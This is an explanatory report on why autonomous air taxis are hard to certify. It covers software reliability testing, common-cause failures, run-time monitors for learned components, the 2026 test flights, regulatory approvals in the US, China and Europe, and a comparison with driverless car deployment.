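One way to save time is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug and on less than 0.1% after they removed six. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and the program would have to run for about 340,000 years before the last of those bugs appeared.

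Running tests faster than real time can work for a system that handles one input a day, but it is harder for a flight control computer, which handles at least ten a second. Cheaper computing has weakened this objection since 1993, and a company could now run a million simulated aircraft at once and complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the result would hold only for the gusts, sensor faults and pilots in the simulator, and accidents often begin with something nobody thought to simulate. Butler and Finelli also pointed out that someone has to check whether the software gave the right answer each time.

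#### Three programs instead of one

A designer could ask three teams to write the same program separately and let the results outvote a single error. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-12}.$$

At one run a second, that is about one failure per 100 million hours. Nobody could test the combined system for that long, but it is easy to test whether a single version errs only once in a million runs. The calculation therefore depends on the versions failing independently.

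Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million test cases each. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate teams can make the same mistake because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

Their programs were much less reliable than flight software, so the experiment does not show how often good programs fail together, and no practical experiment could. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once per 100,000 hours but fail together once per 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers would wrongly conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it is.

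Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a level of reliability low enough to test or give up measuring reliability by experiment. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise finds that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

### What regulators accept instead

For flight software, regulators ask manufacturers for development assurance rather than a measured failure rate. Development assurance is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The one-in-a-billion calculation therefore covers mainly physical failures, such as broken sensors.

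DO-178, the main standard for aircraft software, sets stricter requirements for software whose failure could do more harm. At the strictest level, developers must trace every requirement to the code that meets it, and all the code back to a requirement. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and someone who didn't do the work must check much of it.

The best argument for this approach is the record of computer-controlled airliners, which have flown hundreds of millions of hours with very few fatal crashes due to coding errors. That is strong evidence that careful development works, but it isn't enough to demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours. Even 300 million hours without a failure would show only that the rate was below one per 100 million hours. The airliners also had pilots who could take over. And development assurance can miss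 a bad requirement, as it did with the MCAS software on the 737 MAX.

Manufacturers therefore combine careful development with other defences. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), which preceded the current guidance, said that any one design principle is "seldom adequate" by itself. Its list included backup systems and isolation between systems, but also crew warnings and procedures. An aircraft with no pilot needs software, or a supervisor with a working data link, to act on those warnings.

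### When the backups fail together

Thrun's argument about spare motors shows how much depends on independence. Suppose an aircraft has eight motors, can fly on seven but not on six, and needs ten minutes to land after losing one. If each motor fails independently once per 100,000 hours, the rate at which the aircraft loses a second motor before landing is

$$(8 \times 10^{-5}) \times (7 \times 10^{-5}) \times \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 9 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour,}$$

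which just meets the target. Now suppose that one motor failure in 1,000 also stops another motor, perhaps because a broken blade hits it or because the two share a battery. That adds 80 catastrophic failures per billion hours, about 90 times as many as the independent failures cause.

Extra motors do not protect against a common-cause failure, in which a single fault stops them all, such as a bug in the software that runs every motor controller. EUROCAE's *ED-334* (2025), guidance from Europe's aviation equipment standards body, covers such failures in eVTOL lift and thrust systems. Where engineers cannot show that parts are independent, they must look for shared errors and for failures that spread from one part to another.

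Airliners have had such faults. In 2015 the FAA warned that a counter in the Boeing 787's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. Because the four main units ran the same software, they could all have shut down at once, even in flight, if they had been started at the same time.

A single flaw can also affect many aircraft at once. In November 2025 Airbus told airlines to change the software or hardware on about 6,000 A320-family jets, more than half of those in service, after one pitched down suddenly in flight. Airbus's analysis suggested that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight control data. Most of the jets needed only a few hours' work, but a city that relied on one type of air taxi could lose its whole service during such a repair.

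A fault in flight would be much worse. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 aircraft would have about 11,400 in the air on average. A satellite navigation failure, a network outage or a date-related software error could affect all of them at once, and they would need far more landing pads than any city would keep free.

One crash every ten years and 11,400 crashes on one day every 114,000 years have the same average rate, so the hourly target does not distinguish between them. A regulator might reasonably treat the second as much worse. Operators can reduce the danger of many aircraft crashing at once by installing each update on a few aircraft first, but that will not catch a fault that appears only on a particular date. They can also fit backups with different hardware and software, although Knight and Leveson's results show that different software may still share errors.

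### Why learned components are hard to approve

A camera-based landing system like the one Airbus tested relies on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by training on example pictures. Existing software rules fit neural networks badly. The code is mostly multiplication and addition, and a few pictures may be enough to run every line, so a test that does this gives little evidence that the network is safe. Tracing requirements to code also gives little evidence, because no engineer can point to the numbers that make the network recognise a person on a landing pad.

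Engineers also can't fully specify the task. They can state an altimeter's permitted error in feet, but a requirement to recognise a clear landing pad has to cover snow, glare, fresh paint, umbrellas and objects nobody has listed. The training images become part of the specification, and anything missing from them is a possible gap.

The same statistical limit applies to testing the network. To show that it misjudges fewer than one landing in a million, a company would need 3 million landings without an error. Each approach might supply 300 pictures, but they all show the same pad in the same light and weather, so they count for little more than one independent test. Retraining the network to fix one error can also change how it responds to other pictures, so engineers must repeat much of the testing.

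Regulators have started to adapt to machine learning. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but a pilotless aircraft would need approval for a higher level of autonomy. The FAA's 2024 roadmap proposes starting with lower-risk uses and treats systems that stop learning before they enter service separately from those that keep learning afterward. SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for developing learned components, starting with ones that stay fixed after training.

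Standards for the rest of the aircraft are further along. In May, EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026) announced an updated worked example of a hazard assessment for a whole vertical take-off aircraft, to support EASA's rules. A company can use such an assessment to work out how reliable a landing camera must be, but it still needs an accepted way to show that the camera's network meets that requirement.

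### A simple monitor for a complex system

One way around the problem is to let the complex system fly while a simpler program, called a run-time monitor, supervises it. The monitor repeatedly checks whether the aircraft is about to leave the region from which a simple backup could still save it, and if so, hands control to the backup. ASTM International published a standard for this approach on drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021.

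Suppose a learned system is steering an eVTOL towards a building at speed $v$. The backup takes $\tau$ seconds to respond and can brake at $a$, and the measured distance may be wrong by $e$. The monitor must take over when the distance falls to

$$D = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e.$$

At 10 metres a second, with a half-second delay, braking of 2 metres a second squared and a possible error of 10 metres, it must act 40 metres away. Engineers can test and perhaps mathematically verify a rule this short without understanding why the learned system chose that path.

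A verified monitor also offers a partial answer to Butler and Finelli. Two complex programs may fail on the same difficult inputs, but a very simple monitor may have no faults. Suppose engineers judge there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their proof missed a fault, and assume a faulty monitor would fail every time. If the complex system makes a dangerous error once per 100,000 hours, both would fail together at most about once per 100 million hours on average. Confirming the complex system's error rate would take only 300,000 failure-free hours. The one-in-1,000 figure is still a judgement, and the calculation assumes that the sensors and the backup work.

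That assumption is the main weakness. A monitor that uses the same faulty position estimate as the system it checks will miss the error. Some dangers also have no simple test. A monitor can check that the aircraft is descending towards the right coordinates, but detecting a child on the pad may require another learned system. There is also not always a safe action to switch to, because an eVTOL with a nearly empty battery may be unable to climb away.

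A monitor that takes over too readily will interrupt safe landings. If each of the 100,000 aircraft flew 1,000 hours a year and landed six times per flight hour, the fleet would make 600 million landings a year. One false alarm per 1,000 landings would then cause about 1,600 abandoned landings a day, each of which would use battery power and send an aircraft back into busy traffic.

### The test flights of 2026

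In 2026 three US companies flew autonomous aircraft under a federal programme that allows new aircraft to be tried on real routes before full approval. Two used converted Cessna Caravans, single-engine aeroplanes that need a runway. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that only Elroy Air tested autonomous flight on an eVTOL.

Joby's Caravan left Concord, California, on 8 September and had reached North Carolina's Outer Banks by 16 September, according to Browning's *Joby completes autonomous coast-to-coast US flight* (2026). Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) says the aircraft taxied, took off, navigated and landed by itself. People supervised it from California and an Air Force base in South Carolina, up to 2,323 miles away. The safety pilot on board made no control inputs.

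The Caravan used a busy airport in Phoenix and changed its route to avoid thunderstorms, which a simple autopilot would not do by itself. Joby's claim about control inputs covers the safety pilot, so it does not show how much the remote supervisors contributed to decisions such as the new routes. *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* (Szondy, 2026) gives the length of the crossing as 2,779 nautical miles, which would take about 15 to 19 hours at a Caravan's usual cruising speed of 150 to 185 knots.

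Reliable Robotics flew its Caravan at Albuquerque's main airport in October. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) notes that civil and military aircraft share the controlled airspace there. *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA did not say how long the flight lasted or whether a safety pilot was aboard. AIN reports that a safety pilot was aboard and that a remote pilot supervised from Mountain View, California.

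Elroy Air's Chaparral, a hybrid-electric freighter that can carry more than 500 pounds, spent a week in late August carrying supplies from an airport in Houma, Louisiana, with nobody on board. Popa (2026), in *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana*, reports that it flew over houses while controllers handled it alongside other traffic. The company calls the flights autonomous, but AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) calls the aircraft remotely piloted, so it is unclear how much of the decision-making was automated.

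On the two Caravans, a safety pilot could act as both the monitor and the backup, so those flights mainly tested the complex system. The Chaparral had no safety pilot on board, so its week in Louisiana was the closest of the three to pilotless service, although it carried no passengers.

The companies have not published a combined total of flight hours. Even if the Chaparral flew five hours a day for seven days, it would have added only 35 hours to Joby's 15 to 19. A generous estimate for all three demonstrations is 100 hours. If no serious failure occurred in that time, it would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less often than about once every 33 hours.

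Uncrewed cargo flights can build up flight hours without putting passengers at risk. A hundred uncrewed freighters, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would need 15 years without a crash to show a crash rate below one per million hours. At that rate, the imaginary fleet of 100,000 personal aircraft could have up to 100 crashes a year.

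## What do regulators allow?

During 2026, regulators in the United States and China let companies fly autonomous aircraft on real routes but did not let them sell seats to the public. AIN reported on 1 December that nobody had bought a ticket for an eVTOL air taxi all year, even a piloted one. A passenger service needs at least six kinds of approval and cannot operate if any of them is missing. Several of these approvals assume a pilot on board.

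### The chain of approvals

| Approval | What the regulator checks | Does it assume a pilot on board? |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design meets the safety requirements | Yes, for the leading US air taxis |
| Production certificate | The factory builds each copy to that design | No |
| Airworthiness certificate | This particular aircraft matches the design and is fit to fly | No |
| Operator certificate | The company can train staff, maintain aircraft and run flights safely | Yes, under US air-taxi rules |
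| Pilot licence | The person flying is competent | Yes |
| Access to airspace | The aircraft can avoid others and follow controllers' instructions | Mostly, because the rules rely on eyes and voice radio |

Companies can get some of these approvals out of order. Joby and its rival Archer Aviation obtained US operator certificates by flying conventional aircraft, years before they expected to have a certified eVTOL. A vertiport also needs permission from local authorities, who can refuse it because of noise even if it has every aviation approval.

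Removing the pilot disrupts the rules for operators, crews and airspace, but not those for manufacturing. US rules for air-taxi operators cover the pilot's training, rest and medical fitness, and give the pilot the final say over the flight. A pilotless service would need equivalent rules for the supervisor on the ground. Regulators would have to decide how many aircraft one person may watch, what training that person needs, and who is responsible when the data link drops.

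The New York Air National Guard has flown MQ-9 Reaper drones from Syracuse's civil airport since 2019 without a second aircraft alongside to watch for traffic, according to AIN's *FAA eVTOL Integration Pilot Program Flips the Script on AAM Certification*. The Reapers share runways with airline flights that carry 2.8 million passengers a year. Syracuse is a stronger precedent for remote piloting than for autonomy, because each Reaper has a trained crew on the ground. It also involves a handful of aircraft rather than hundreds.

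### US rules for air taxis with a pilot

In October 2024, the FAA settled most questions about crews with a rule for powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. Pilots need a licence for that category and a further qualification for each model. There were almost no civilian instructors for these aircraft, so the rule lets manufacturers' test pilots train the first ones. It also allows training in aircraft with a single set of controls under certain conditions, because many air taxis have controls for only one pilot.

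The rule also sets out when these aircraft follow helicopter or aeroplane rules. An aircraft that can land vertically anywhere along its route may carry a helicopter's 20-minute energy reserve instead of the 30 minutes required of an aeroplane by day. The 30-minute reserve would take up more than half the battery of the hypothetical air taxi described earlier. The rule lasts ten years, to give the FAA time to gather experience before it writes permanent rules, and it assumes a qualified pilot on board throughout.

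The FAA treats each model of these aircraft as a special class because no ready-made design standard exists. It assembles requirements for each model, mostly from the rules for aeroplanes and helicopters. It published final requirements for Joby's and Archer's air taxis in 2024. Since then the companies have had to show, through analysis and testing, that their aircraft meet each requirement. FAA pilots must also fly an aircraft before the agency certifies it. As of 1 December 2026, no eVTOL had an FAA type certificate.

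### Flying before certification

A White House order of June 2025 created the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, which lets state and local governments team up with manufacturers and operators to fly real missions before the aircraft have type certificates. The three companies' autonomous test flights took place under this program. The FAA chose eight projects in March 2026 from more than 30 proposals, and they now cover 28 states. Each participant signs an agreement with the FAA that can permit commercial flights under experimental approvals. The FAA plans to use what it learns over three years to write lasting rules.

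Most of the early work is carrying cargo. In July, Beta Technologies of Vermont flew the first missions, using two electric aeroplanes to relay a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. Both aeroplanes used runways. Cargo and medical flights put fewer people at risk and meet less resistance from regulators, so companies can use them to gather data while they wait for approval to carry passengers.

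The program changes the order of the approvals without removing any. A company can fly commercially under it for a limited time on agreed routes, but still needs a type certificate to run an ordinary air-taxi service wherever it likes.

#### Joby and Archer

Joby and Archer once planned to start commercial flights in 2025 and now aim for 2027, according to AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026). They face different obstacles.

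Joby says the program allows paying passengers on its aircraft only after FAA test pilots have begun flying it for certification. It expects those pilots to start training in the first half of 2027. Joby estimates that the certification flights that follow typically take six to 18 months, so flights starting in mid-2027 would end between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. Joby could therefore carry its first paying passengers a year or more before it has a type certificate. In its latest filing to US financial regulators, Joby still gave 2026 as the target for carrying its first passengers, but its finance chief told investors that commercial operations would begin in 2027.

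Archer plans to carry passengers in its Midnight air taxi under a market survey certificate, an experimental approval that lets a manufacturer demonstrate an aircraft to possible customers. The FAA issued one for Midnight in November 2026, but it covers only take-offs and landings on runways. Archer has not yet flown Midnight from a hover into forward flight on its wings with a pilot on board, which Joby did with its own aircraft in April 2025.

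To add vertical flight, Archer must complete the piloted transition and log 50 hours of flight testing, which would take 150 flights at 20 minutes each. Even then, Archer would need permission beyond a market survey certificate to charge fares for Midnight flights over a city, because the FAA's general rules forbid carrying people for hire in experimental aircraft and restrict flights over densely populated areas. That permission would most likely come from the pilot program.

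A company that announces its "first passengers" may therefore be carrying its own employees, showing the aircraft to a buyer, or selling seats under a temporary agreement. None of these requires a certified design.

### How would the FAA certify an aircraft with no pilot?

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is trying to go straight to a pilotless air taxi. Its Generation 6 aircraft carries four passengers, and people on the ground would supervise it. It first flew in December 2025, taking off vertically and hovering at Hollister, California, with nobody on board. Wisk has since rolled out a second test aircraft.

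Wisk's Generation 6 is also a special class, but the requirements for Joby and Archer are only a starting point because they assume a crew on board. For example, a rule that the aircraft must warn its crew of an overheating battery does not improve safety if no crew is there to land. The FAA would have to require instead that the aircraft respond by itself, or that a supervisor can respond in time over a link of stated reliability. It would also have to replace the requirements for cockpit displays, how easily a pilot can control the aircraft, and what the pilot does after a failure.

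According to AIN, Wisk's aircraft needs an entirely new regulatory framework, and Dan Dalton, a Wisk vice president, calls the company a "pathfinder" for the FAA's policy on autonomy. Wisk and the FAA are still working out part of the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet, while the company builds and tests the aircraft. Wisk could meet every requirement for the airframe and motors and still have to wait for the rules on supervision.

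Wisk joined the Texas project in the federal pilot program, but it plans to begin there with conventional, piloted aircraft that will fly the intended air-taxi routes and collect data for certifying the autonomous system. Dalton said the Generation 6 might carry passengers within the program's three years, but that the company might not reach that stage in time. Wisk aims to have the aircraft certified for commercial service before the end of the decade.

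Airspace is a separate problem. Wisk has taken it on by buying SkyGrid, the company behind the proposed automated flight rules. Dalton compared these to the rules for airliners at high altitude, where aircraft rely on the autopilot to hold their height precisely and may have to leave the airspace if it fails. The comparison is fair for navigation, but an airliner has a crew to fly it elsewhere, while Wisk's aircraft would have to find its own way out. SkyGrid is testing its procedures in simulations with the FAA and NASA, but neither the FAA's type certificate nor Wisk's own plans can bring those procedures into force.

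### The proposed drone rule

Part 108 is a proposed US rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. Operators currently need individual waivers or other special approvals for most such flights. The proposal would let drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds fly at or below 400 feet under standing permits and certificates. Manufacturers would declare that their designs meet accepted standards instead of obtaining type certificates. The operating company would bear most of the responsibility, and its staff could oversee many automated drones at once.

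In 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to propose the rule and 16 months from the proposal to finish it. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, almost eleven months late, which made the final rule due on 7 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final rule since 10 July. It was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Missing the deadline would not cancel the rule, and the final text may differ from the proposal.

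#### Who should give way?

Small drones must currently give way to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a drone would still have to give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device. But in many places, an aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to the drone.

According to Ryan, the drone would still have to yield to aircraft that are arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C), or flying over the most densely populated areas. The change would therefore matter most over farmland, small towns and thinly settled suburbs.

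Private pilots object that they cannot avoid drones they cannot see. If a light aircraft at 100 knots meets a delivery drone flying the other way at 50, the pilot needs 12.5 seconds to get clear, and so must see the drone while it is still about 965 metres away. At that distance, a drone 1.5 metres wide looks about a sixth as wide as the full moon, and pilots often fail to see even full-sized aeroplanes. If the pilot cannot see the drone, and the drone has no sensor to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position, avoiding a collision would in practice depend on luck.

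Pilots' groups also point out that crop dusters and helicopters have good reasons to fly below 400 feet. Some gliders, balloons and vintage aircraft have no electrical system to power a transmitter. The proposal would also shift part of the cost of preventing collisions from a new industry to people already using the airspace.

Drone operators reply that few piloted aircraft fly that low away from airports, so encounters would be rare. A pilot could carry a portable, battery-powered transmitter for much less than the price of installed ADS-B Out, but sensors that can detect aircraft that aren't transmitting would add weight and cost to every drone in a fleet.

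Drone operators make a strong case for cheap transmitters, since one small device would make an aircraft detectable to every drone with a receiver. But this is a better argument for asking pilots to broadcast than for making pilots who don't broadcast yield to drones. The FAA also seems to have seen a difficulty, because in January 2026 it reopened the comment period specifically on transmitters and right of way.

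#### What the rule would mean for passengers

An air taxi climbing or descending through the drones' altitudes would keep its priority under the proposal if it broadcast its position. The exception for heliports would protect it further near the ground, provided the final wording also covers vertiports. A rule that brings many more drones into low airspace would still add to the traffic air taxis have to avoid.

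The rule would also let the FAA test parts of a future air-taxi system on aircraft with nobody aboard. Operators would coordinate their flights through approved data services, as some already do around Dallas, and one team would supervise many aircraft. If that works at scale, regulators will have evidence about staffing, data sharing and software that they can't get from a few test flights. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call the rule only a starting point for commercial scale.

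The Part 108 proposal does not cover carrying people, flights above 400 feet, or how a passenger aircraft should avoid traffic that broadcasts nothing. GAO found that drones and other aircraft lack a two-way link, and the proposal leaves that to later work. A manufacturer's declaration may be enough for a parcel drone, but regulators have given no sign that they would accept one for an air taxi, so Part 108 would do little to shorten Wisk's route to certification.

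### China's certified air taxi

China has gone furthest in approving a pilotless passenger aircraft. Its aviation regulator has approved the design, production and airworthiness of the EH216-S, a two-seat aircraft with 16 rotors built by the Guangzhou company EHang. The aircraft can fly about 30 kilometres, at up to 130 kilometres an hour. In March 2025 the regulator also gave an operator certificate to Hey Airlines, a joint venture between EHang and the city of Hefei (Yan, 2026, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*).

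EHang (2026) expected commercial flights to begin in March 2026, but they did not. In August, the company told investors that its Hefei operation, which had a complete set of certificates, was still waiting for approval to sell tickets to the public. It also withdrew its revenue forecast for the year (Wu, 2026, *Commercial approval delayed, EHang withdraws full-year revenue guidance*, in Chinese).

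#### Why the wait?

EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, attributed the delay in the Hefei approval to a serious accident in late June involving a light-sport aircraft with a pilot on board. He said the accident had no direct connection with EHang's aircraft but had made regulators more cautious about the whole industry.

The accident can explain only part of the delay, because it happened three months after the March launch date. In July EHang gave the Chinese news site Ifeng a different explanation, saying that it and its operating partners were working to meet extra operating and safety requirements from the regulator (Ifeng's *Behind EHang's layoffs* (2026)). Cai Mingjun, an industry adviser quoted in the same article, said that companies with national certificates still have to work out local conditions city by city.

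In Dawan News's *Hefei's Luogang Park air taxi begins commercial trial operation* (2026), Jiang Chuanjin, a director of Hey Airlines, said that an airworthiness certificate shows that an aircraft matches its design, but that safe operation also depends on people, surroundings and management. The company had no foreign example to copy, so it had to devise its own staff training, insurance, maintenance standards and emergency plans.

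#### Were tickets on sale?

Staff at the Hefei site confirmed to a visiting Ifeng reporter on 14 July that it had not opened public ticket sales for pilotless sightseeing flights. Jiang said in August that the flights were for invited customers and journalists. In July, some reports, including *The flying taxi has been "five years away"* (Moran, 2026), wrongly said that sightseeing tickets for pilotless two-seaters were already on sale in two Chinese cities.

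The company's aircraft carry passengers with no pilot on board, but only on a fixed sightseeing route that ends where it began. The company calls these flights a commercial trial, and people can book a visit through an app. It plans to add routes between two places once it has the airspace and permits.

The published flight counts are hard to reconcile. In early August, Dawan News reported a total of over 3,000 safe flights at Hefei and Guangzhou. On 8 September, Yan reported over 5,000 passenger flights in Hefei alone. Unless the two figures count different things, Hefei would have had to average more than 50 flights a day in between. If 5,000 flights took place without a serious failure, they would show with 95% confidence that the rate of such failures is below about 1 in 1,700 flights. That record alone would not justify opening the service to the public, whatever the reason for the delay.

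#### After August

No report up to early December described the start of public ticket sales in Hefei. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* refers to an "indefinite regulatory stall at home". EHang has meanwhile looked abroad, with a scheme that it promises will help foreign regulators approve its aircraft in months instead of years. It also hoped to obtain a commercial operating certificate in Thailand by the end of 2026.

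Sri Lanka was the first country to join the scheme. On 11 November it announced that EHang could test the two-seater there, and its aviation minister and deputy minister took a short flight in Colombo, according to Xinhua's *Sri Lanka licenses Chinese manufacturer to test pilotless air taxi service* (2026). The approval covers only testing, so Sri Lanka is behind Hefei.

China's experience is still strong evidence that a national regulator can certify a pilotless passenger aircraft. It also suggests that regulators decide separately when to allow the first ticket sales to the public, and that they may postpone that decision because of an accident involving a quite different machine.

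### Europe's two sets of rules

In 2024 the European Union adopted operating rules for piloted air taxis. They cover pilots' qualifications, operators, energy reserves and the choice of landing sites. Commercial aeroplane and helicopter pilots can qualify by training on a particular air taxi. A company that wants to fly passengers over a European city in a piloted air taxi therefore knows roughly what it has to do, although the design must also meet the one-in-a-billion target.

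A pilotless air taxi falls under the EU's drone rules instead, which divide drone flights into three categories by risk. Any flight that carries people belongs in the strictest category, "certified", and needs a certified aircraft, a certified operator and, if someone flies the aircraft remotely, a licensed remote pilot. EASA wrote the detailed rules for piloted air taxis first and left pilotless passenger flights for a later stage, so a developer would have to agree much of the detail with regulators case by case.

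National authorities can permit a demonstration flight under conditions written only for that flight, such as keeping people out of the area below. EHang's 2026 flight in Switzerland therefore does not show that it had approval for a European service.

Developers of piloted air taxis in Europe have also had trouble raising money. Two German companies, Lilium and Volocopter, filed for insolvency in late 2024, before either had a certified air taxi. Certification takes years, during which a company has almost no income, so it can run out of cash before its aircraft is certified, even when the rules are clear.

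### Could you buy one and fly it yourself?

An American can already buy a small eVTOL and fly it without a licence. Under Part 103, the US rules for ultralights, a very light single-seat aircraft needs no type certificate, airworthiness certificate or registration, and the person in it needs no pilot's licence or medical examination.

In return, the aircraft must be small and slow. A powered ultralight must weigh less than 254 pounds empty and fly no faster than 55 knots at full power. The weight limit includes allowances for floats and safety equipment such as a parachute. Pivotal, another Californian company, designed its single-seat Helix eVTOL to fit these limits. Kitty Hawk designed an early aircraft, the Flyer, under the same rules.

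Part 103 does not limit how much of the flying a computer does. A largely automated ultralight could carry an untrained owner over open country, with the owner accepting most of the risk. The rules protect everyone else by restricting where it flies. An ultralight may not fly over any congested area of a city, town or settlement, or over an open-air crowd. It needs permission to enter controlled airspace around airports and must give way to all other aircraft. It can fly only in daylight, or in twilight if it has a suitable light and stays outside controlled airspace.

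Part 103 bans ultralights from flying over congested areas at any height. Someone commuting from a suburb to a downtown office would break this rule soon after take-off, unless they could follow a river or other open ground all the way. The FAA decides case by case whether an area is congested, rather than by a fixed number of houses. Part 103 also allows flights only for sport or recreation, which probably rules out a daily commute.

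Regulators would find it hard to relax these limits while keeping the exemptions, because nobody outside the company has checked an ultralight's batteries, software or structure, or tested its occupant. A failure over a field mainly threatens the person who chose to fly, but over a city it also threatens people on the ground.

#### Light-sport aircraft

Light-sport aircraft come between ultralights and fully certified aeroplanes. Their manufacturers declare that a design meets FAA-accepted industry standards, which costs far less than getting a type certificate. In July 2025 the FAA issued a rule that replaced the weight limit with limits based mainly on speed. The rule allowed larger aeroplanes with up to four seats, and since July 2026 it has also allowed powered-lift aircraft.

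This could eventually give private buyers a more capable eVTOL than an ultralight, but they would need at least a private pilot's licence with a powered-lift rating, because the 2025 rule did not extend the simpler sport pilot licence to powered-lift aircraft. They also could not run the aircraft as an air taxi, because the rules forbid carrying passengers for hire in light-sport aircraft.

Light-sport aircraft may fly over cities, but they must follow the general rule for congested areas, which keeps aeroplanes at least 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 2,000 feet, except when taking off or landing requires flying lower. Pilots must also stay high enough to land after an engine failure without undue danger to people below. Over a dense district with no open space nearby, an eVTOL that glides badly might have to fly higher than a short trip allows to meet this condition.

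Experimental aircraft, which include most home-built ones, may not fly over densely populated areas or along busy airways without specific FAA permission. Private buyers can therefore avoid much of the cost of certification as long as they stay away from the places where commuting by air would save the most time. To fly regularly between a home and a city office, they would need an aircraft approved to a standard closer to an air taxi's, and a landing site at each end that local authorities allow.

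## Did pilotless aircraft arrive before driverless cars?

Driverless cars arrived first. In September 2026, passengers in California took more than 1.5 million rides in Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. No company was yet known to be selling seats on pilotless aircraft to the public. Pilotless aircraft are ahead only in formal certification.

### Rides, miles and flights

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, a year after Thrun's forecast. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Its mileage grew slowly at first. Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles without a driver 14 years after Google began the project. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million.

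On 1 September 2026, Waymo added Tampa, San Diego and Denver, bringing its driverless service to 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes, but Bloomberg's estimates for each city, listed in the German version of Herger's post, total more than 3,600 cars, about a third of them around San Francisco. In late October, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

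The most detailed figures come from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo provided 1,528,823 rides there in September, or about 51,000 a day. That was 50% more than a year earlier, although rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, 47.9% of them without a rider, so total mileage overstates how much transport the service provides.

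*Baidu Q3 results* (Yang, 2026) reports that Apollo Go, Baidu's Chinese robotaxi service, had reached 30 cities worldwide by October. Its cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and have driven more than 390 million in total. These figures can include tests with a person at the wheel. *Can Wuhan's robotaxi model go nationwide?* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the 30 cities are at different stages, from road tests to fully driverless service. Driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in one quarter, but Baidu did not disclose its fleet size there.

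Robotaxis are still a tiny part of traffic. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, or about 200 million a year. US vehicles covered 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so at that rate Waymo would drive about one mile in every 15,000.

Pilotless passenger aircraft have flown far less than driverless cars have driven. EHang's two-seat EH216-S had made nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries by mid-October, according to Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026). That total does not separate flights with passengers from empty ones. Waymo's California cars provide that many rides in two days. Even if every EH216-S flight had covered the aircraft's full 30-kilometre range, the total would be 3 million kilometres, which those cars drive in just over five days.

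### Which came first?

| Meaning of "arrived" | Driverless cars | Pilotless passenger aircraft | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First certified | US regulators issue no type certificate for cars | EH216-S in China, October 2023 | Aircraft |
| First sold to the public | Phoenix, 2020 | No known public sales by early December 2026 | Cars |
| In use at scale | 1.5 million rides a month in California alone | Nearly 100,000 flights ever | Cars |

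Even in China, pilotless aircraft have only a narrow lead over driverless cars in certification. Apollo Go started a commercial driverless car service in Wuhan in August 2022, 14 months before EHang received its type certificate.

Thrun's forecast was therefore wrong about both the date and the order. His company, Kitty Hawk, closed before the deadline, having announced in September 2022 that it would wind down. Its Heaviside aircraft never carried a paying passenger. Wisk took over the Cora air taxi and has yet to certify its pilotless successor.

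### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

On city streets, Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The best independent evidence is a study by three researchers, two of them at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

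Their main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to federal regulators, while people leave many real crashes unreported. The researchers reduced 1,692 federal records from all companies to 736 separate crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

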